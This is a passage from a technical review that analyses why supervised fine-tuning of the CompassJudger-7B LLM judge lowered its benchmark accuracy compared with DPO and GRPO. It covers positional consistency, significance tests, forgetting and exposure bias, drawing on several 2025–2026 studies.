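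The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged every pair 20 times. If the verdicts included both correct and incorrect ones, one judgment of each kind formed a DPO pair. If all 20 verdicts agreed, the original pair became a verdict-only example. The SFT student trained on the correct half of this data, which was at most 10,000 of the roughly 200,000 teacher judgments. The DPO loss included an SFT term, and both students trained for one epoch.

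A third version of the judge had no teacher. Xu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the judge writes a group of judgments for each pair, here 32. A rule gives each judgment one point for the right verdict, then adds half a point if the format is correct or subtracts half a point if it is not. Training makes the judgments that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. (The paper's final judge, with 56.86 on JudgeBench, used a modified form of this method.)

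| Training | Consistent accuracy: JudgeBench | Consistent accuracy: ReasoningJudgeBench | Positional consistency: JudgeBench | Positional consistency: ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.14 | 37.69 | 68.86 | 68.58 |
| SFT | 42.86 | 32.97 | 62.86 | 57.11 |
| DPO | 46.57 | 38.84 | 68.29 | 69.66 |
| Plain GRPO | 52.00 | 41.34 | 73.43 | 75.52 |

Xu and colleagues stress that both SFT and DPO lowered the judge's score on JudgeBench. They suggest this happened because the teacher's text is unlike what the student would write and because the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn. Their discussion leaves out DPO's small gain on ReasoningJudgeBench.

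### Most of the loss is lost consistency

Consistent accuracy can fall for two quite different reasons. The judge may start choosing wrong answers, or it may stop giving the same verdict when the answers change places. The two columns for each benchmark are enough to separate these effects. Converting the ReasoningJudgeBench percentages back into pairs gives:

| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changed with the order | Average accuracy |
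|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 559 | 458 | 466 | 53.4% |
| SFT | 489 | 358 | 636 | 54.4% |
| DPO | 576 | 457 | 450 | 54.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 613 | 507 | 363 | 53.6% |

After SFT, the judge was right in both orders on 70 fewer pairs and wrong in both orders on 100 fewer, so its verdict changed with the order on 170 more pairs. If each of those counts as half right, average accuracy rose by a percentage point, about the size of the sampling error. Someone who showed the judge each pair once, in a random order, would probably have noticed no loss.

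GRPO had the opposite effect. The judge's verdict depended on the order of the two answers for 103 fewer pairs. The number of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 54, but the number it got wrong in both orders rose by 49. On this benchmark, GRPO made the judge much more consistent but hardly any more accurate.

This can happen because a judge that sticks to its guesses gets twice the consistent accuracy of one that guesses anew each time. All four versions have an average accuracy close to 50% on ReasoningJudgeBench, so they must be guessing, or following some irrelevant preference, on a large share of the pairs. Training can therefore change their consistent accuracy a lot by changing how they guess.

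The JudgeBench results give a little more support to the idea that SFT did real damage. SFT lowered average accuracy from 64.7% to 61.4%, while GRPO raised it to 65.3%. But after SFT, the number of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose only from 69 to 70, while the number whose result depended on the order rose from 109 to 130.

These calculations assume that every output contained a readable verdict. If SFT made the judge's format less reliable, some of the pairs counted here as order-dependent contained an unreadable verdict, and average accuracy would be lower than calculated. On ReasoningJudgeBench, about 30 pairs with one unreadable and one wrong verdict would cancel SFT's apparent gain.

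The loss of consistency is still a serious fault in a judge. A developer who runs the judge with the responses in both orders and keeps only the verdicts that agree would discard 43% of the SFT judge's results on ReasoningJudgeBench, compared with 31% for the original. The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had a positional consistency of 67.16% on the same benchmark, ten points above the SFT judge, so the student did not simply pick up the teacher's level of inconsistency. However, there is much stronger evidence that SFT made the judge less consistent than that it made the judge worse at finding errors.

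### How much could be chance

All four versions judged the same pairs, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. Only the pairs that exactly one of two judges gets right matter for this test. If training loses b pairs and gains g, then

z = (b − g) / √(b + g)

and a value above about 1.96 would come up by chance less than 5% of the time, counting differences in both directions.

Xu and colleagues report only how many pairs each judge got right. These totals give b − g but not b + g, where b is the number of pairs only the original judge got right and g is the number only the trained judge got right. For SFT on ReasoningJudgeBench, the original judge got 559 pairs right and the trained judge got 489, so b − g is 70. The sum b + g is largest, at 1,048, if no pair was judged correctly by both, and z is then 2.16. The loss is therefore statistically significant however much the judges'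 successes overlap. If their successes were independent, z would be about 2.7, and it is probably higher because one judge was trained from the other, which makes their successes likely to overlap more. The evidence for a fall in positional consistency is stronger, with a z of at least 5.1.

The JudgeBench result is weaker. The SFT judge got 22 fewer of the 350 pairs right than the starting judge, which gives a z of at least 1.2, or 1.7 if the two judges' successes were independent of each other. The z passes 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, only if the starting judge was also right on at least about 98 of the 150 pairs the SFT judge got right. That seems likely, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

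After DPO, the judge got nine fewer pairs right on JudgeBench and 17 more right on ReasoningJudgeBench, a net gain of eight. The JudgeBench loss would be statistically significant only if the original judge and the DPO judge differed in correctness on at most 21 of the 350 pairs, and training almost certainly changed more than that. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that DPO harmed this judge, though it does show that 10,000 targeted examples produced no clear benefit.

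The judge trained with GRPO got 124 more pairs right than the one trained with SFT on ReasoningJudgeBench, and 32 more on JudgeBench. This lead is solid, with a z-score of at least 3.7 on ReasoningJudgeBench. GRPO's lead over DPO was 37 pairs on ReasoningJudgeBench and 19 on JudgeBench, which could be chance. Compared with the starting judge, GRPO gained 54 pairs on ReasoningJudgeBench and 10 on JudgeBench. The gain of 54 is about at the edge of significance if the successes were independent.

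None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. Two students trained on the same data can turn out differently because of random choices such as the order of the examples, and Xu and colleagues report one run per method. Some of their other runs give a rough idea of how much scores can vary. When the GRPO training data included every pair in both orders, the judge scored 38.84 on ReasoningJudgeBench with 16 judgments per prompt and 42.01 with 32 judgments and twice the training time. These two versions of one method differ by about three points, compared with a drop of just under five points after SFT. Repeating the SFT run a few times with different random seeds would take little compute and would show how much of the drop is typical.

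### What else differed between the runs

Even if every new run showed the same drop in accuracy after SFT, several features of the experiment other than imitating a teacher could have caused the drop or made it larger.

**The student, CompassJudger, had already been through distillation.** Cao and colleagues trained it mainly on judgments from Qwen2.5-72B, so it had probably learned most of what it could from ordinary teacher judgments. The new judgments came from a different family of models. A fresh round of SFT can overwrite earlier training, and a specialised judge has more judging skill to lose than a general model. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, with their own reinforcement learning method, but they report no SFT or DPO version. Distilling the same 10,000 pairs into that model would be the most useful missing control.

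**The reasoning came only from pairs on which the teacher's verdicts varied.** Because unanimous pairs became verdict-only examples, the SFT student trained on little or no reasoning about the pairs the teacher judged most reliably, and its examples probably contained more lucky guesses than a random selection would have. Yu and colleagues did the reverse for RISE-Judge, keeping GPT-4o's reasoning for SFT only if GPT-4o chose the better answer in both orders. Using one dataset for both SFT and DPO makes the two methods easier to compare, but it may well have put SFT at a disadvantage. Training on a teacher's guesses could also make a judge's verdicts less stable. The student's verdicts did become less stable, but the experiment can't show that the guesses were the cause.

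**SFT used a much higher learning rate than DPO or GRPO.** The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model. Its peak was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, while GRPO used a constant 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the SFT rate was 20 times that of DPO and ten times that of GRPO. These are conventional choices, and Yu and colleagues used even higher rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. But their SFT stage started from a base model that had a great deal to learn, while CompassJudger was already a finished judge. With a lower learning rate, SFT might have done less harm than the table shows, or had no effect at all.

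GRPO had far more text to learn from. For each labelled pair, the SFT student saw one judgment and the DPO student saw at most two, while the GRPO judge wrote 32. All three methods used the same number of labelled pairs, so the comparison is fair for a team short of labels. However, they didn't use equal compute, and the experiment doesn't show what SFT could do with several correct judgments per pair.

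**The prompt affected the baseline.** Xu and colleagues' prompt raised CompassJudger-7B's JudgeBench score by 3.4 points, more than the score fell after DPO. Compared with the baseline without their prompt, the same DPO score would have been a small gain. They were right to use one prompt for every version, but the size of the prompt's effect is another reason not to conclude much from the DPO result.

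The experiment used one teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 38.84 on ReasoningJudgeBench, only about one point more than the untrained student. Teams usually distil from a teacher that is clearly better at the task. The experiment applied the usual distillation method to hard material with a common open teacher, and its result may not hold for a teacher that can solve the problems.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, members of the same group (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later trained three other students, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, on teacher judgments of answers to olympiad-style mathematics questions. They used SFT, DPO and a combination of the two. They trained one version of each judge on weaker models' answers and another on stronger models' answers, then tested both on the stronger models' answers. The judges trained on stronger answers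 scored 4.3 to 7.0 points higher than those trained on weaker answers with DPO, but only 0.3 to 2.0 points higher with SFT. As in the earlier experiment, SFT gained little from harder and better-matched material. However, the comparison is between trained judges, so it doesn't show whether any of them fell below the model it started from.

The closest parallel to the drop in accuracy after SFT is Atla's first 70B judge. Atla trained it from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, using SFT alone, and it did worse than the original model on unfamiliar tasks. This is only loose support, because the student and teacher data were different and the tests were easier. Still, it means SFT can probably do harm even when the student is not already specialised.

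### Other distilled judges on the same benchmark

Xu and colleagues also tested publicly released judges on ReasoningJudgeBench. If distillation generally damaged judging on hard problems, these judges should score below general chat models of the same size. Mostly they do not:

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step | Everyday | Specialist | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.85 | 29.60 | 29.85 | 28.67 | 30.21 |
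| CompassJudger-7B | 50.38 | 34.95 | 32.62 | 38.00 | 37.76 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 51.15 | 28.60 | 31.69 | 36.00 | 34.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.23 | 41.30 | 31.69 | 25.67 | 35.67 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 51.54 | 37.29 | 28.92 | 36.00 | 37.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38.46 | 48.49 | 35.69 | 40.33 | 42.28 |
| CompassJudger-32B | 60.77 | 49.16 | 38.15 | 38.00 | 46.53 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 55.38 | 45.65 | 27.69 | 40.33 | 42.35 |

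(CompassJudger-7B has 37.76 here and 37.69 in the training comparison, a difference of one pair.)

RISE-Judge-32B beats Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by almost six points on RewardBench, but by only one pair on ReasoningJudgeBench, with 628 correct against 627. It got 44 more mathematics pairs right than Qwen did, but 26 fewer everyday pairs and 17 fewer multi-step ones. The gain came in mathematics, the subject its training data covered best. The rest of that data was general preference and safety data.

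The same thing happened to some degree with all five trained judges in the table. Each beat the chat model of its size on mathematics by 12 to 22 points. Results in the other three categories were mixed, and the two 7B judges gained more than the larger ones. Judge training evidently made these models better at checking mathematics, or at least more consistent on it, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

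These comparisons are less controlled than the experiment with CompassJudger-7B. RISE-Judge-32B was trained from the raw base model, not from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues' training data had about one general chat example for every four judging examples, while the Instruct model had gone through its developer's much larger post-training programme. A tie between the two could mean that RISE-Judge's training added a great deal to the base model, or that a conventional chat model was already about as good a judge. RISE-Judge also wasn't trained purely by distillation, because its DPO stage used no teacher judgments. Xu and colleagues ran it with its own prompt, which differed from those used for the Qwen models and CompassJudger.

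On JudgeBench, RISE-Judge-32B scored 46.86 overall, with 60.71 for mathematics, 52.38 for coding, 46.75 for knowledge and 36.73 for reasoning. The 7B version, with less than a quarter of the parameters, scored about two points lower overall, at 44.57. On the PPE sets, which use answers from weaker models, the 32B version scored 52.53, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 50.86. GPT-4o scored higher on JudgeBench (50.29) and ReasoningJudgeBench (45.25), even though it had written nearly all of the answers in both, which meant the pairs were chosen to be hard for it.

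### Fine-tuned judges on JudgeBench in 2024

The suspicion that fine-tuning does little for hard judging, or even damages it, goes back to the first JudgeBench results. Tan and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned judges, most of them trained on human preferences or on GPT-4's judgments. Eight scored between 13.14 and 40.29, while GPT-4o scored 56.57 with a good prompt:

| Judge | JudgeBench score | Pairs with conflicting verdicts |
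|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.14 | 29.14% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.14 | 59.71% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 26.86 | 54.57% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.86 | 52.29% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.71 | 38.00% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 36.57 | 43.71% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B, further trained | 39.43 | 43.71% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 40.29 | 40.00% |
| Skywork, 8B | 53.43 | 18.86% |
| Skywork, 70B | 57.43 | 18.29% |

These scores are weak evidence of what fine-tuning did. The weakest judges started from models such as LLaMA-7B and Vicuna, which were already far behind GPT-4o. Many pairs exceeded the 2,048-token limit of PandaLM and JudgeLM, so Tan and colleagues cut the beginning of both answers and kept the end, where the final result usually appears. These judges therefore often had to assess a solution without seeing its first steps. PandaLM also declared a tie in 479 of 700 runs, and two ties on the same pair count as an error.

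Measuring what the training changed requires comparing a judge with the model it came from. Tan and colleagues do this for three judges, and all three improved. Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.43 and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 40.86, a gain of 44 pairs that is significant by the same paired test (z of at least 2.4). The 70B judge improved from 52.29 to 57.43, a gain of 18 pairs, which could be chance. Both judges improved most on mathematics, the smaller from 44.64 to 73.21 and the larger from 60.71 to 73.21.

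Prometheus 2 appears to have gained even more, but for a less interesting reason. Its base model is Mistral-7B, which scored 7.43 by nearly always choosing the first answer. With the Arena-Hard prompt it scored 6.57, after declaring a tie in 618 of 700 runs. Training on GPT-4's judgments gave it the habit of choosing between the answers, and that alone would have raised its score considerably. (Tan and colleagues' appendix sets these figures against 38.31 for Prometheus 2, which is its score on the knowledge questions. Its score on the whole benchmark was 34.86.)

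So no judge in the 2024 results scored below its own starting model. Skywork's gains also don't show that a teacher's reasoning helps. The base models used the Arena-Hard prompt, which permits ties, while Skywork's judges used their own prompt and never gave a tie. Skywork also trained its judges on a mixture of proprietary and public data, and the benchmark results can't separate the effect of any teacher-written reasoning in that data from the effect of the preference labels.

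## The first proposed cause: training text and test cases unlike what the judge knows

Xu and colleagues propose two causes for the drop after SFT. One is that the teacher's judgments are unlike what the student would write. Researchers call such text "out-of-distribution", but they also use the term for a test that has harder questions than the training set, or answers from stronger models. These are separate problems, because training on unfamiliar text can make a judge worse even when the test closely resembles the training pairs, and a judge that wrote all of its own training text can still do badly on an unfamiliar test.

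### How improbable text changes a model

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. A model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. SFT pushes up the raw score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gave it. The push is about ten times as strong when p is 0.01 as when p is 0.9. A judgment full of low-probability tokens therefore changes the student far more than one it might have written itself.

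Much of that change may have nothing to do with judging. For the pair about number bases, a student might naturally write "A misses a base", while the teacher writes "Response A terminates its enumeration prematurely". The criticism is the same, but the student assigns a low probability to almost every word of the teacher's version. Learning this phrasing changes parameters that the student's other skills also depend on, so those skills can get worse.

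### Mistakes that the teacher's text never contains

A second difficulty is that the student continues from the teacher's text throughout SFT but must continue from its own text at test time. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Suppose the student is judging the same pair and mistakenly writes that 49 is not a valid base. The teacher rarely made such mistakes, so the student's training data contains few examples of what to write after one, but thousands of judgments in which the verdict follows from the statements before it. The student will therefore most likely write that B has included an invalid base and A is better, which is a wrong verdict supported by reasoning that looks orderly.

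A simple calculation shows how fast this can grow. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each token and T the number of tokens. If the student recovers at once from each slip, the expected number of bad tokens is εT. If it never recovers, a slip at the first token spoils all T tokens, a slip at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number is up to about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and a judgment of 270 tokens, that is 0.27 bad tokens with immediate recovery and up to 37 without recovery. The chance of at least one slip is 24% for that judgment and 83% for one of 1,792 tokens, the average for RM-R1. Real judges fall somewhere between the two cases because they sometimes correct their errors.

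The classic work on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that a learner can do better by practising on-policy than by studying recorded demonstrations, even if the same expert supervises both. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models.

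Exposure bias fits the main problem in the Salesforce results after SFT, which was verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that makes errors at random points will often make one in one answer order and not in the other. But even before SFT, the student continues from its own text and makes errors, so SFT would lower its accuracy only if it made those errors more frequent or harder to recover from. This could happen if the teacher does in one step what the student can only do in three, and the student learns to imitate that step without the ability to do it correctly.

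### Forgetting under SFT and under reinforcement learning

Several experiments from 2025 measured how much worse a model gets at other tasks when it learns a new one, though none of them involved training judges. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. For the mathematics SFT data, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, and kept one with the right final answer. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry solutions. The reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and rewarded only correct answers. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping other abilities.

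As the models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models also improved on the new task but lost much of their ability on the six benchmarks, most of all after training on mathematics. Larger models had the same trade-off, which appeared on chemistry in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts the loss. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities π have moved from the original model's, π₀:

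KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum runs over possible outputs y, and the researchers averaged it over prompts x from the new task. A toy experiment shows why two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence. A small network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 when it sees an even image. It is always right, so reinforcement learning has nothing to change. SFT on data with every even image labeled "0" might move the network to 0.96 for "0" and 0.01 for each of the other even digits. The network would still always be right, but its KL divergence would be about 2.1.

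In this toy setting, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. When the researchers calculated the labels closest to the original network's own outputs and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that the choice of training text matters more than the loss.

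Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explains why reinforcement learning changed few parameters while imitation changed many, a difference that a common version of the explanation relies on. Their models stored parameters with few significant digits, so many of the small updates from reinforcement learning rounded to zero. With a more precise format, performance was identical and the updates were no longer confined to a few parameters. The size of the parameter changes also predicted forgetting poorly, accounting for between 34% and 58% of the variation in the toy setting.

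On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that preference training on other models' text caused about as much forgetting in the student as SFT. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, with both correct and incorrect answers. A simple on-policy method that used only the student's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also uses incorrect answers. However, the SimPO result may not apply to the DPO judge in the Salesforce experiment, which had a reference model and a learning rate at least 20 times lower.

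### A student's own text is not always safe

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a teacher closer to the one in the Salesforce experiment. The SFT data consisted of correct responses from that teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger students. A negative loss is a small improvement.

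| Student and task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
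| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These are very large losses for SFT, but improbable text can't be the whole cause. In another version of the experiment, the student wrote the training text itself before training began, and SFT used only its correct responses. This text can hardly have been improbable to the student, yet the student still forgot a great deal. Forgetting largely disappeared only when the student wrote fresh text at the start of each round of training. So a model also forgets when it keeps training on text it wrote some time ago.

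Chen, Razin and colleagues also dispute the rule proposed in *RL's Razor*, reporting that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. The two groups agree that on-policy text protects a model's other skills, but disagree about whether distance from the original model explains why.

The learning rate also matters. The default for SFT in *Retaining by Doing* was 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate that Xu and colleagues used. In a test with the student's own text, the lower rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the student also learned less. Any losses from the Salesforce SFT run were therefore probably smaller than those in the table.

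Theory gives no firm prediction for judges either. Chen, Razin and colleagues used bell curves to simulate imitation of new data and on-policy training. When a single curve stood for the whole model, imitation destroyed slightly less of the old knowledge than on-policy training did (0.64 against 0.70 of the overlap). When one curve stood for the old knowledge and another for the new task, imitation lost 0.12 and on-policy training lost almost nothing. They argue that the two-curve version is closer to a real language model. That seems right for a chat model learning arithmetic puzzles, but it is less clear for a finished judge learning to judge again, because its old skill and new task are nearly the same.

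### Strong teachers and small students

Some teacher text may be too difficult for a small student, even if the student learns its style. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mix of long and short reasoning, or of text from larger and smaller teachers. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difficulty to small models' limited capacity and uses a medium-sized teacher, which writes reasoning of medium length, between the strong model and the small one.

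This could explain why a student copies steps it can't perform, but it doesn't explain the Salesforce result well. The student there had 7 billion parameters, more than twice the 3-billion limit. Its teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was an ordinary chat model that did not write very long reasoning. The teacher was also hardly better than the untrained student on ReasoningJudgeBench, so its strength probably wasn't the problem.

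### When the test changes the rules

The best-known evidence that SFT copes badly with unfamiliar tests is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In one of its tasks, a model had to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model navigated streets with compass directions during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama that had already gone through some SFT, and used equal compute. These are the scores under the changed rules:

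| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered every score, as it did in the Salesforce experiment. But these tests mark as wrong the answers that SFT taught the model to give. A model that has learned to answer "north" will fail when only "left" and "right" are accepted, however well it can read the map. A judge doesn't have this problem, because its task is still to pick the correct answer when the questions get harder.

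In these experiments, the model also had help during reinforcement learning that a judge doesn't get, since it received feedback from a checking program on whether its attempt was right and could try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the text card game under the changed rules by 5.99 points with ten checks and by 0.48 points with one. A judge gives one verdict without feedback, so the smaller figure is more relevant. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed completely when they skipped the initial SFT, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not score.

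Later work questions whether the weakness lies in SFT itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. It also cites earlier results in which small models learned to reason better from a teacher's text than from reinforcement learning.

### Judges facing newer models and new questions

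Singh and colleagues tested unfamiliar cases most directly, because they trained judges and varied the answers and the questions separately. Their questions came from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They sorted the nine models that wrote the answers by how often each solved the DeepScaleR problems. Four older models solved 17% to 26%, and five mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. They paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. GPT-4o, the teacher, judged each pair several times, and the researchers kept only the pairs it sometimes judged correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

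The next table shows consistent accuracy for judges trained only on the older models' answers to DeepScaleR questions. Each cell shows the score on older models' answers before the arrow and on newer models' answers after it. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Student | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8 | 46.1 → 41.9 | 39.4 → 33.9 | 58.5 → 55.3 |
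| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1 | 45.9 → 41.9 | 56.4 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 53.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0 | 47.5 → 46.6 | 68.6 → 65.4 | 71.4 → 65.2 |

All nine trained judges did worse on the newer models' answers, losing 3.6 points on average, and Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges are not "future-proof". But the untrained judges lost 3.5 points on average, so most of the decline seems to come from newer models' answers being harder to judge, whether or not the judge has trained on older ones. Retraining on the newer answers does help, so matching the training answers to the test answers has some value.

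Even when both the questions and the answers were unfamiliar, each trained judge beat its own starting model by 6 to 28 points. On MMLU-Pro, the gains under the same conditions were 6 to 18 points. The untrained judges may have been at a small disadvantage because the prompt asked for a verdict in a fixed format and did not explicitly ask for an explanation.

Unfamiliar questions had a clearer effect than unfamiliar answers. Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the training set. Untrained judges' scores on the two sets of questions differed by no more than two points. The DeepScaleR judges trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, scored 2.8 to 10.2 points lower on questions they had not seen. Those trained with SFT alone scored between 4.7 points lower and 0.6 points higher. Judges evidently remember something about the questions, perhaps the answers,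 after three passes through the data. The effect was smallest with SFT alone, which fits poorly with the slogan that SFT memorises, although judges that gain less from training also have less to lose.

All of the SFT scores are below 50%, the consistent accuracy of a judge that picks an answer at random and sticks to it, so SFT may have made these judges more consistent without making them better at finding errors. Consistency alone can't explain the scores above 60%, because those judges must have chosen the right answer more often than the wrong one.

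### Smaller gains where judging needs more reasoning

If SFT struggles with hard cases, its benefit should shrink as cases demand more reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on JudgeLM's dataset of 100,000 pairs with GPT-4's judgments, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and tested both versions on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 human-labelled pairs. On F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, the original model scored 59.8, the SFT judge 68.0 and the GRPO judge 75.1.

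They also divided part of the test into five categories and estimated how many pairs in each one needed reasoning:

| Category | Pairs needing reasoning | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Gain from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 15.2 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 8.4 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 14.1 |
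| Everyday tools | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 3.6 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 5.6 |

The gain from SFT falls by about 0.41 points for each extra percentage point of pairs that need reasoning, but with only five categories, a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. The gain from GRPO over the untrained model also falls, about half as steeply, so part of the pattern comes from the categories rather than from SFT. GRPO's lead over SFT grows steadily with the need for reasoning, from zero to about 4.5 points, and this trend is much less likely to be chance.

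That lead may come from the order in which the judges wrote their reasoning and scores. The GRPO judge had to reason before scoring, but in the SFT judgment that Chen, Hu and colleagues print as an example, the scores come before the explanation, as they do in the output of JudgeLM's judges. If all the SFT judgments had this form, the SFT judge could not use its written reasoning to reach a verdict, and it would fall behind where reasoning mattered. The comparison would then test the effect of this order at least as much as that of the training method.

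The reasoning labels are also unreliable. Each judgment was rated, using a prompt, from 1 to 10 for how much reasoning it needed, and ratings of 5 or more counted as needing it. In one example from the paper, the task is to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the answers given are x = 2 and x = 0. It received a 3, with the comment that checking is easy and that x = 2 is correct, but the only real solution is x = 4. A comparison of two sets of notes on American history received a 7.

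Xu and colleagues point out that neither of JudgeLRM's two benchmarks focuses on reasoning. In the JudgeLRM study, SFT improved the judge in all five categories, so the study offers some evidence that SFT helps less on harder material, but none that it makes the judge worse.

### How well the two shifts explain the lost accuracy

Unfamiliar test cases can't explain the Salesforce result by themselves. The SFT and GRPO judges trained on the same labelled pairs and faced the same two benchmarks, yet the SFT judge got worse and the GRPO judge improved. Unfamiliarity explains that difference only if SFT copes with unfamiliar cases much worse than GRPO does. The card game and navigation experiments support that idea, but under conditions unlike judging. Singh and colleagues' judges, by contrast, still showed large gains from SFT when tested on new questions and newer models' answers.

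Unfamiliar training text is a better candidate, but the forgetting experiments support it only indirectly. In those experiments, SFT made models better at the task they were trained on and worse at others, whereas the Salesforce judge got worse at the task it was trained on. Both results would make sense if SFT overwrote CompassJudger-7B's earlier training as a judge. Singh and colleagues' students, which were general chat models, improved.

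The learning rate could explain much of the same evidence. Singh and colleagues tried four rates for SFT and got the best results at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Xu and colleagues used the highest of the four, 1 × 10⁻⁵. The DPO judge in the Salesforce experiment was trained on the same teacher's text at one-twentieth of that rate and did not clearly get worse. The most likely explanation is therefore that unfamiliar text did some damage because the learning rate let it change an already trained judge too much. This is still a guess, because Xu and colleagues did not report how much probability the student assigned to the teacher's judgments.

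The missing measurement is cheap. For a judgment o of T tokens, the student's average surprise is

S(o) = −(1/T) log π₀(o | x)

where π₀ is the student before training. Comparing S for the teacher's judgments with S for the student's own would show whether the teacher's text was unfamiliar at all. DPO needs log π₀(o | x) for every judgment it trains on, so the DPO run must already have calculated most of the necessary numbers.

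A high value would show that the text was unfamiliar, but not that this caused the harm. To test the cause, a researcher could build two training sets from the 20 judgments that the teacher wrote for each pair. One set would use the correct judgment with the lowest S and the other the correct judgment with the highest S, with lengths kept similar. The sets would have the same teacher, pairs and verdicts. If only the student trained on the high-S judgments lost accuracy, unfamiliar text would be the likely cause, provided a check of some examples found the reasoning equally sound in both sets. If both students lost the same amount, that would be evidence against this explanation. Repeating both runs at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ would show how much the results depend on that rate.

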